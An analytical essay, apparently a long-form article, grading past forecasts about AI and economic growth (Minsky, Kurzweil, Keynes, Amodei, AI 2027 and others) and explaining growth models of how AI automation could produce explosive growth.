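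Minsky's most famous forecast may be a misquotation. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself and reach genius level within months. Histories of AI report that Minsky later insisted Darrach had misquoted him.

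There is some reason to believe Minsky. Darrach carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", and a forecast of three to eight years is hard to reconcile with Minsky's forecast, only three years earlier, of within a generation. Still, the quotation is long and detailed, and Darrach says he checked the timetable with other researchers. Many of them thought it "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was "give us 15 years". If Darrach reported them accurately, what Minsky said matters less, because his colleagues' more cautious deadline of 1985, which Simon had also set, passed long ago too.

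In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that it could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Nobody built one in that time, but "more probable than not" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, so it is unclear how much the miss counts against his forecast.

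Turing's own forecast was less ambitious and came closer. In 1950 he predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questioning. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran such a test with GPT-4, and judges took it for a person 54% of the time. That was about 24 years later than Turing had forecast. Turing's test is also easier than Kurzweil's version, which gives the judges much longer.

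### Radiologists, code and AI agents

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as a miss, because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and the country still had a shortage.

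The headcount is good evidence against Hinton's advice. A doctor who began the usual five years of training in 2016 would have finished in 2021 with excellent job prospects. But it doesn't directly test his claim about performance, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better. By 2020 programs matched radiologists at some tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms. Radiologists also choose which scans to take, compare them with a patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors. Hinton was partly right about reading images but wrong about the profession, and even the ten years he allowed ended in late 2026.

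Musk's April 2024 forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 also failed. He effectively conceded this in January 2026, when he said he expected AGI that year. If superintelligence arrived in November 2026, as he claims, his forecast was about 11 months early. If the right date is the end of 2027, as he wrote in August, it was two years early, though it looked only about 20 months ahead. He couldn't defend the forecast by citing models' breadth of knowledge, which already exceeded any person's when he made it.

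Amodei's forecast about code is harder to grade. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025. He did not specify whose code he meant, but he was discussing AI's effect on jobs in general, so most listeners would have understood him to mean the software industry.

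He was wrong by a wide margin about the industry as a whole. In April 2025 Google's head said AI wrote over 30% of the company's new code, and Microsoft's head put the share there at 20% to 30%. Google's share would have had to roughly triple in five months, and both companies were ahead of most others in adopting AI. His forecast was close for Anthropic alone. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code there and at some companies it works with. Outsiders could not check this, and the share depends on which code is counted, since AI can write most of the lines in early drafts but fewer of those in the finished product.

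The 12-month forecast came true for at least one product, by Amodei's account. The economist Andrew McAfee writes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that he asked Amodei in January 2026 whether AI had written essentially all of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool for office work, and Amodei said yes. AI Forecast Ledger marks the 90% forecast as missed, which is fair on the natural reading but leaves out how early Anthropic itself came close.

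Altman was more cautious, writing in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as another miss. Programmers began handing whole tasks to agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025, so the part about joining the workforce is defensible for one occupation. The claim about output is much weaker. In October 2025, Karpathy still thought agents couldn't use a computer reliably or learn on the job. Because Altman said only that these things "may" happen, his forecast wasn't strictly wrong, but he would have deserved little credit if they had happened.

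### Milestones that came early

Experts have underestimated AI too. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Go has far more possible moves than chess, so Deep Blue's method would not have worked for Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it might take ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and about two years after Coulom's.

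In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. A few years earlier, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to achieve a gold-medal score by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%.

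AI Forecast Ledger records the gold medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, the only hit among the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026. He came closer than Christiano, but he gave the medal only a 16% chance, so it is odd to credit him with predicting it. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, even though they took rapid progress in AI very seriously.

The Riemann proof also surprised Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis. He told the news agency AFP that he "really did not see this coming at all" and didn't think any human had been about to find the proof, Gulf News reported.

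### Keynes and the Long Boom

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be "between four and eight times as high". He published the essay during a slump, when many people thought the rapid growth of the nineteenth century was over. He based his forecast on extending a trend. Capital that grows by 2% a year, for example, becomes about seven times as large in a century. His range corresponds to annual growth of 1.4% to 2.1%.

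By 2022 US output per person was 7.3 times its 1930 level, according to Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*. That is an average of 2.2% growth a year. If output per person grows by more than about 1.15% a year from 2022 to 2030, it will end slightly above Keynes's range, and at 2% a year it will reach about 8.6 times the 1930 level. Measuring from 1930 slightly overstates the growth, because output per person fell by nearly a tenth that year. Britain has grown more slowly and is in the lower half of the range.

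Keynes's forecast was conditional on "no wars and no important increase in population". Neither condition held, yet the figure held up despite a world war. He was much less successful at predicting what people would do with the money. He thought that economic scarcity would largely cease to be a problem and that people might work 15 hours a week. Americans are about as rich as he expected, but full-time workers still work around 40 hours. Musk makes the same leap from high output to the end of scarcity when he predicts that money won't matter within ten years, and he allows far less time for it to happen.

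In July 1997 the technology magazine *Wired* published a forecast by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden of "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment", as Dunn (2022) recalls in *The end of the Long Boom*. They expected open markets and new technology to bring growth that "could eventually double the world's economy every dozen years", according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of their later book. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20-Year Boom* reports that the book puts sustainable growth at 4% to 6% a year. Doubling every 12 years requires 5.9% a year, close to the top of that range.

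| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years (1997 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (doubling every dozen years) | 12 | 4.2 |
| 4% (lowest rate in the book) | 17.7 | 2.7 |
| 3.7% (world average, 2000 to 2019) | 19 | 2.5 |

The lower end of the range was therefore nearly right for the world economy, thanks partly to growth in China and India, but the upper end was far too high. For the United States, even 4% was too high. US growth exceeded 4% in every year from 1997 to 2000, which must have made the Long Boom forecast look good at first. But from 2002 to 2024 it was above 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, and the 2021 figure was a rebound from the pandemic recession.

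Schwartz and Leyden's article listed ten things that could cut the boom short, including a new cold war between the United States and China and an uncontrollable plague. Karpf notes in *The Curse of the Long Boom* that people rediscover the list on social media every year or so and laugh nervously at how much of it came true. The list makes Schwartz and Leyden look perceptive about risks, but it also makes their forecast very hard to refute, since at least one of the ten was likely to happen in 25 years.

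### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on US productivity that avoids most of these problems. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. He expected AI to speed up productivity growth only after a delay, because firms must first spend time and money reorganizing. McAfee, his friend and co-author, reported in early 2026 that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory.

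The bet was still open in December 2026, but Brynjolfsson's chances looked fairly good. Productivity rose by 2.7% in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). In August 2026, 14 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 66% chance of winning. If growth averaged 2% over the decade's first six years, for instance, he would need an average of just over 1.5% over the remaining four to win.

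Brynjolfsson may need only a modest rise in productivity growth to win the bet. When Gordon took it, he pointed out that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so the growth rate seemed to need to rise by more than 60%. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) puts the 2010s figure at about 1.5%, perhaps because statisticians have since revised the data. From that starting point, the rate needs to rise by only 20%.

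Brynjolfsson could also win without being right about AI, because the bet's terms don't require AI to be the cause. The pandemic, for example, changed how people work and which businesses survived. Daniel Rock, another economist who expects Brynjolfsson to win, told McAfee that any AI effect already in the statistics probably came from the machine learning of the 2010s, since generative AI was still too new.

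### Why famous failures mislead

AGIRecord's entries on Simon and Newell and on Minsky each have a field headed "Why it is considered incorrect", a format that doesn't accommodate forecasts that came true. AI Forecast Ledger records successes too, but it collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", and moderate forecasts rarely get much attention. Its score of one hit in five is therefore weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

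People's memories are selective in the same way. Minsky's "three to eight years" is famous, but few people quote his colleagues who thought it wishful, or the chess expert who laughed at Simon. Many accounts of Keynes dwell on the 15-hour week, which he got wrong, and mention the growth figure only in passing. Hut's forecast of a century for Go was the largest error in the table, but it was too pessimistic, and people who collect failed AI forecasts are usually looking for hype.

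Even a complete archive of AGI forecasts would have a further problem. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, whether AGI is four years away or four hundred. Suppose that in 1965 ten people had predicted AGI for 1970, 1980 and so on up to 2060, and that it actually arrives in 2030. By 2026 six of the ten would have failed and none would have succeeded, even though one of them had the year exactly right.

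The earlier failures show that expertise in AI does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Simon, Newell and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time and worked with the best programs of their day, but they were still wrong by decades. When the head of an AI company gives a date today, their knowledge of the technology is a reason to listen, but Simon's audience had the same reason to listen to him.

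## Studies that score many forecasts at once

Famous misses are a biased sample, so several researchers have collected large numbers of forecasts and judged them all by the same rules. The results still depend heavily on who judges them. For example, published scores for Ray Kurzweil's predictions range from 7% to 94%.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using, for example, the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Most of the dates were still in the future, so he and Kaj Sotala could not judge their accuracy. They instead examined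 whether forecasters agreed with one another and whether experts differed from non-experts.

Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, and seven fell after 2100. But many put AI between 16 and 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They mention a common explanation for the cluster, that a date about twenty years off makes the forecaster's work seem important but can't be proved wrong during their current career.

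Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to expect experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts the arrival of AGI gets that feedback. People are also much better at forecasting progress that takes only sustained work than progress that needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs a new idea, since no one could sensibly estimate when mathematicians would solve it.

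The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and at least two others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

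The table combines his new figures with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same data. "AGI researchers" here are people working specifically towards human-level AI.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
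| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, but AGI researchers didn't necessarily know more. People who were already optimistic about AGI may have been more likely to work on it, which could also explain the optimism at AI companies. The samples are also tiny, and the medians for futurists and "others" come from only six people each. The AGI researchers' median was 2033, 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. Most of the dates that heads of AI companies now give are even earlier.

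AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions that were not about general AI, which left 65 entries. It found that forecasts made before and after 2000 placed general AI about equally far in the future. By the measure used earlier, the slippage for forecasters as a group was therefore close to 1. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the data could hardly have shown a large change.

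The six predictions from before 1980 were the exception. All of them put AI less than 30 years away, and the median for the whole set was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. But six people who chose to speak publicly may not have represented their field. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 colleagues. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that those colleagues were more cautious than the six, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

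Later data also show public statements giving dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, though the gap varied a great deal between surveys, and in one case the survey gave the earlier date. People with exciting views are presumably more willing to publish them. This is a good reason not to treat executives' statements as the opinion of the whole field, but it doesn't justify adding ten years to each executive's date, because the gap comes from a period when typical forecasts were for dates decades away.

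### The Maes-Garreau law

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that a life-changing technology will arrive shortly before they would die, when it could still save them. He named this the Maes-Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, whose ideas had influenced him. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, seems to fit it well, since he expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, when he will be about 81.

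Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts instead compared forecasters' ages with their predicted time to AI. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive when they were about 80, a 30-year-old would put it 50 years away and a 70-year-old only 10, so older forecasters would give much shorter timelines. In the cleaned data, the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. Wishful thinking about their own survival may still influence some forecasters, but it doesn't explain forecasters' dates in general.

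### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

A forecaster who makes many smaller predictions on the way to AGI can build up a record before AGI arrives. Kurzweil did this in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counts 147 predictions for 2009 and rates 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two categories give him a score of 86%. He was still quoting that score to Fortune (2017), though he conceded there that he had been wrong about self-driving cars. In an earlier count, reprinted in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he rated 102 of 108 predictions as correct or essentially correct.

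In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade the same forecasts. He divided the text for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers from the forums LessWrong and Reddit made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. He allowed predictions until 2011 to come true. He told the volunteers to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have understood it, to give no benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous, and not to mark down obvious predictions.

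A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade and graded them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages. In the table, "right" includes predictions judged essentially correct or weakly true, and "wrong" includes those judged weakly false.

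| Judge | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | Up to 6% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86% and the volunteers' 42% comes from how they interpreted the wording of the predictions, not from predictions that came true late. The predictions Kurzweil called "essentially correct", which he expected to come true within a year or two, add only 8 points to his score, and the volunteers had also allowed two extra years.

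One prediction was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil marked it correct. He argued that phones and music players are personal computers, and that people carry them in their pockets or clip them to their sleeves, citing examples such as a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a reader in 1999 would probably have expected computers built into the clothes themselves, and an investor who acted on the prediction would have backed makers of electronic fabric.

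Kurzweil began another prediction with "Cables are disappearing" and wrote that screens, printers, microphones and pointing devices would communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct too, because he had not written that cables would be gone by 2009. Armstrong himself graded it weakly true, though his own office was full of cables. Some readers of his assessment thought the prediction was false, since almost every screen still had a wire. They all agreed about the state of office equipment in 2009 but disagreed about whether "are disappearing" describes a trend or a result.

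Kurzweil's middle category also includes some misses. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. He admitted in 2010 that they did not, but marked the prediction "partially correct" because good dictation software had just reached phones.

The scores also depend on how the judge divides the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true. A judge who treated the passage as a single prediction would have recorded one miss and no hits. Splitting can also lower a score, because separate predictions about the uses of a technology all fail if the technology doesn't appear. This happened to the 2019 forecasts, many of which assumed that people would spend much of their lives in convincing virtual reality.

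None of these scores has a baseline. Armstrong considers even 30% far better than chance, because most of the statements are specific and a specific statement can be false in many more ways than it can be true. That seems right, but nobody asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things, so we don't know whether Kurzweil did better than a well-informed engineer would have. The volunteers were also a small, self-selected group who may have missed some products that existed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate. That is a fair reading of the 2009 results, but the 2019 results were considerably worse.

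Kurzweil's way of grading matters for his forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. He argues that if a machine first passed in 2033, he would still be essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable reply to those critics, but it is much less helpful to someone who has to decide what to do before 2029, and it would leave no clear date by which the forecast had failed.

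### Other futurists

The lowest score for Kurzweil, 7%, comes from a software engineer who in 2022 reviewed futurists from Wikipedia's list. He took Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia rather than from the full text of the 1999 book. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several other futurists too vague to score. For comparison, he gave the programmer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%.

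The engineer thought the worst forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only slightly, while the better ones had detailed knowledge and learned from their errors. This is plausible, but his evidence is weak. He was the only judge, and he picked the successful forecasters from memory because he already knew they had done well. Caplan's perfect score has a simpler explanation. He bets against other people's extreme claims, and anyone can get close to 100% by predicting that unlikely things won't happen.

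A more favorable assessment appeared the same year, when the research group Arb Research scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned the work and titled his summary *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. The choice of writers probably raised the scores, because all three are still famous, and writers whose predictions held up are more likely to stay famous.

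### Panels that expected too little from AI

Recent panels have made the opposite error, underestimating AI's progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to predict AI's results on several tests. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. The institute compared their answers with the outcomes in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across that result and three sets of test scores, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

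These forecasts are much easier to grade than Kurzweil's, because the questions had fixed criteria and the panellists gave probabilities. But four results are a small sample, and they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve after 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four. The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters, which suggests that knowledge of AI helps with near-term questions about AI even if it doesn't help much with dates for AGI.

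In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on a newer panel also seemed to be expecting far too little progress, judging by recent benchmark results. The panellists had by then seen several years of fast improvement, so inexperience with language models is no longer a good explanation for the low forecasts.

A panel can underestimate AI's benchmark scores and still be right to doubt early AGI, because benchmark tasks, like METR's, are tidier than the work in most jobs. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have underestimated AI by predicting a score of 60% on a mathematics test by 2026, but correctly predicted that it could not replace an accountant by then.

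### How AI 2027 graded itself

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later compared the scenario's numbers with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

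A pace is more informative than a count of hits and misses. Suppose every milestone in a scenario arrives, but at 75% of the predicted speed. A strict judge who checks each one on its due date would give the scenario 0%, the same score as a scenario in which nothing happened at all. The pace also gives a rough way to correct the later dates. If a scenario puts an event T years after publication and progress runs at a fraction p of the predicted speed, the event should arrive after

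T / p years.

An event due in April 2027, two years after publication, would then arrive in May 2028 (after 3.1 years) at 65% of the pace, or in December 2027 (after 2.7 years) at 75%.

The authors graded their own work, as Kurzweil did, and had to decide how to combine very different measures into one figure. They published an unflattering result, which is some evidence of good faith. The bigger problem is that the early part of the scenario covers a period of steady improvement, whereas the later part depends on AI speeding up AI research. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace before that point is weak evidence of whether the acceleration will happen.

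### What a low hit rate implies for today's claims

It is tempting to use past AGI forecasts as a base rate. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data contain no successes, and a standard rule for estimating the chance of success after s successes in n trials is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With s = 0 and n = 15, the next forecast would have a 1 in 17 chance of being right, or about 6%. But the rule assumes that the trials are independent, like coin tosses, and all 15 forecasts failed for the same reason, that AGI had not arrived by 2012. Another hundred failed predictions of AGI for 1990 would have lowered the estimate without adding any information about 2028.

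The failed forecasts are more informative about methods. Armstrong and Sotala found many arguments that AI would arrive once computers reached some level of power, often one based on the brain. Such arguments work only if more computing power is enough to produce AI, which forecasters often didn't show. Today's forecasts have the same gap when they extend a trend in training compute to a date for AGI without explaining why no new ideas are needed. Demis Hassabis partly fills the gap by saying that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, but his dates then depend on guessing when those breakthroughs will come, which is the kind of forecast people are worst at.

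Moravec had to estimate what computers would be able to do from how fast they could calculate, but forecasters can now follow AI systems' time horizons and learn within months whether a trend has continued. This gives them some of the feedback that earlier forecasters lacked, though only about benchmarks and not about AGI itself. A forecaster who has repeatedly been right about the next year's systems deserves more trust about the year after that, and somewhat more about AGI.

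The dates also no longer cluster around twenty years away. Forecasters who gave that date did not expect to be tested soon, so they could be suspected of choosing a safely distant one. Most heads of AI companies now give dates within about four years, so that suspicion does not fit them. They may be just as wrong as earlier forecasters, but people will be able to question them about the results.

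## What growth theory says about an economy that doubles in a few years

In standard growth theory, an economy can double every few years once machines can replace people in nearly all work. Economists who accept this still disagree about whether it could happen soon, mainly because a few tasks that only people can do may hold back everything else.

### Why rich countries grow at about 2%

Most growth models start from a production function, an equation for the output an economy gets from its technology, capital and labour. A simple version is

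Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65.

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, or technology in a broad sense. The exponents are the average shares of income that capital and labour received in US private business between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, just as adding a second identical factory with its own workers would. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 27%, since a worker gains less from a second computer than from the first. A country that starts to save more will therefore grow faster for a while, until all the extra saving goes into replacing worn-out capital.

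Better technology doesn't run into this limit, and it also makes more capital worth having. Once capital has caught up, output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by 0.65. Jones and Tonetti put the growth of A at 1.2% a year, which gives 1.8% annual growth in output per worker. Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has been roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

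Technology improves because people look for new ideas, and ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists often write this as

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−φ) × R^λ,

where R is research effort, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research speeds up discovery. For A to keep growing steadily, research has to increase fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The growth rate of A then equals r times the growth rate of research, with r = λ/φ.

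In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take r to be about 0.32, based on US estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises A, the level of technology, by only 25%, and research effort must grow by almost 4% a year for A to grow by 1.2% a year.

People have always done the research, so in these models long-run growth depends on population growth. An r of 0.32 implies that output per person grows about half as fast as the population. An appendix to Erdil and Besiroglu's paper uses more favourable estimates, equivalent to an r of 1, which imply that output per person grows about 1.4 times as fast. On either estimate, a country at the technological frontier can't reach 10% growth, because human populations never grow fast enough. Research has grown faster than the population partly because a rising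 share of people do it, but that share can't rise forever, so without AI, growth should eventually slow.

### Machines as workers

Investment can expand capital within a few years, but not the human workforce. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, investment could expand the supply of labor too. Output would be used to buy more machine workers and more capital, which together would raise output in proportion and so pay for still more of both. Growth could then stay high even if technology stopped improving. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is coming, agree that an extended version of a model they teach to undergraduates produces a growth explosion for this reason.

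Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for how fast such an economy would grow. With a labour share of 0.7 and fixed technology, it is

growth = 1,262 × s / c^0.7 − wear,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and c is the dollar cost of the hardware that does one person's work. They take 10¹⁵ operations per second as a best guess for the brain's computing power, which cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. With a saving rate of 20%, growth comes to 30% a year if nothing wears out.

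Wear would greatly reduce this growth, however. Their price estimate assumes chips last three years, so about a third of the machine workforce would need replacing every year. If other capital wears out at 5% a year, wear would cut growth from 30% to 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply in a footnote that saving 40%, as some East Asian countries have done, would restore 30% growth even if all capital wore out at 30% a year.

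Other assumptions matter as much. If the brain's computing power is ten times their best guess, growth before wear drops from 30% to 6%. Adding $100,000 per worker for a robot body, about what they say an industrial robot costs, would instead cut it to 7%. But they also estimate that the cost of computing halves every two and a half years. After ten years, the same computing power would cost a sixteenth as much, and growth before wear would be seven times as high. The formula is therefore good evidence that fast growth doesn't require new technology, but not of how fast growth would be.

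Finding consumers for the output is also a problem. If the human population doubles, output can double by supplying twice as many people with the same things. But if the new workers are machines, as in Musk's forecast of a billion robots, the same number of people must find uses for all the extra goods. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this would make explosive growth harder without better technology, but reply that giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times and need no new inventions.

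### When research pays for more research

AI could also produce ideas. Higher output would then pay for more AI research, which would improve technology and raise output again. Whether growth accelerates depends on how much each round adds.

Suppose output rises by 1% and people invest the usual share of it. Research also rises by 1%, which eventually improves technology by r%. The inputs that money can buy rise by 1% as well, which raises output by d%, where d is 0.35 if money can buy only capital and 1 if it can also buy machine workers. Output therefore ends up r + d percent higher. Growth accelerates when

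r + d > 1.

If the feedback is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the effect dies out. With r at 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates if d is above 0.68. The table gives the feedback for both their estimates of r. When people do the research, higher output can't increase their number, so only the feedback through capital remains.

| Who does the work | Feedback if r = 0.32 | Feedback if r = 1 |
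|---|---|---|
| People do the research and other work | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Machines do the research, people do other work | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| Machines do everything | 1.32 | 2 |

Automating all work passes the threshold on either estimate, but automating research alone passes it only on the more favourable one. The claim that automated research could cause explosive growth by itself therefore depends heavily on how quickly ideas become harder to find. The condition also assumes that technology explains growth. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that some economists consider institutions, such as property rights, more fundamental.

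An economy can pass the threshold and still take a very long time to explode. Jones and Tonetti use a simple approximation in which an economy that starts at growth rate g becomes infinite after

1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years,

where Φ measures the strength of the feedback and growth accelerates if it is above 1. Starting from 3% growth, that takes 33 years if Φ is 2 and 333 years if it is 1.1. No real economy would become infinite, of course. The equation would stop applying once something that money can't buy ran short.

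### The long-run record

Before the nineteenth century, higher output produced more workers, because better-fed populations grew. If more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, population should grow faster the larger it gets. The economist Michael Kremer tested this prediction in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). World population roughly followed the predicted pattern from prehistory until the 1960s.

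Kremer also compared places that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which was also their order by population. Everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is a clever test, but it covers only five places, which also differed in other ways, such as which animals people could domesticate.

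In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in *Science* that fitted about two thousand years of population estimates:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the predicted population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. It became infinite when the remaining time reached zero, on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population that day was about 8.3 billion.

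| Start of year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

For 15 years after publication, the equation's population forecasts looked too low. But world population growth had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, and by 2000 it had fallen to about 1.3%, compared with the 3.7% implied by the equation. Birth rates fell as people became richer and better educated and gained access to contraception. Extra output no longer led to extra people, which ended the feedback that had made growth accelerate.

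The equation's failure is a good reason to distrust any curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It is weaker evidence against explosive growth from AI, because the theory explains both the past acceleration and its end. If companies could turn output into AI workers, they would restore the broken link between output and the number of workers, and AI workers would take much less time to make than people do.

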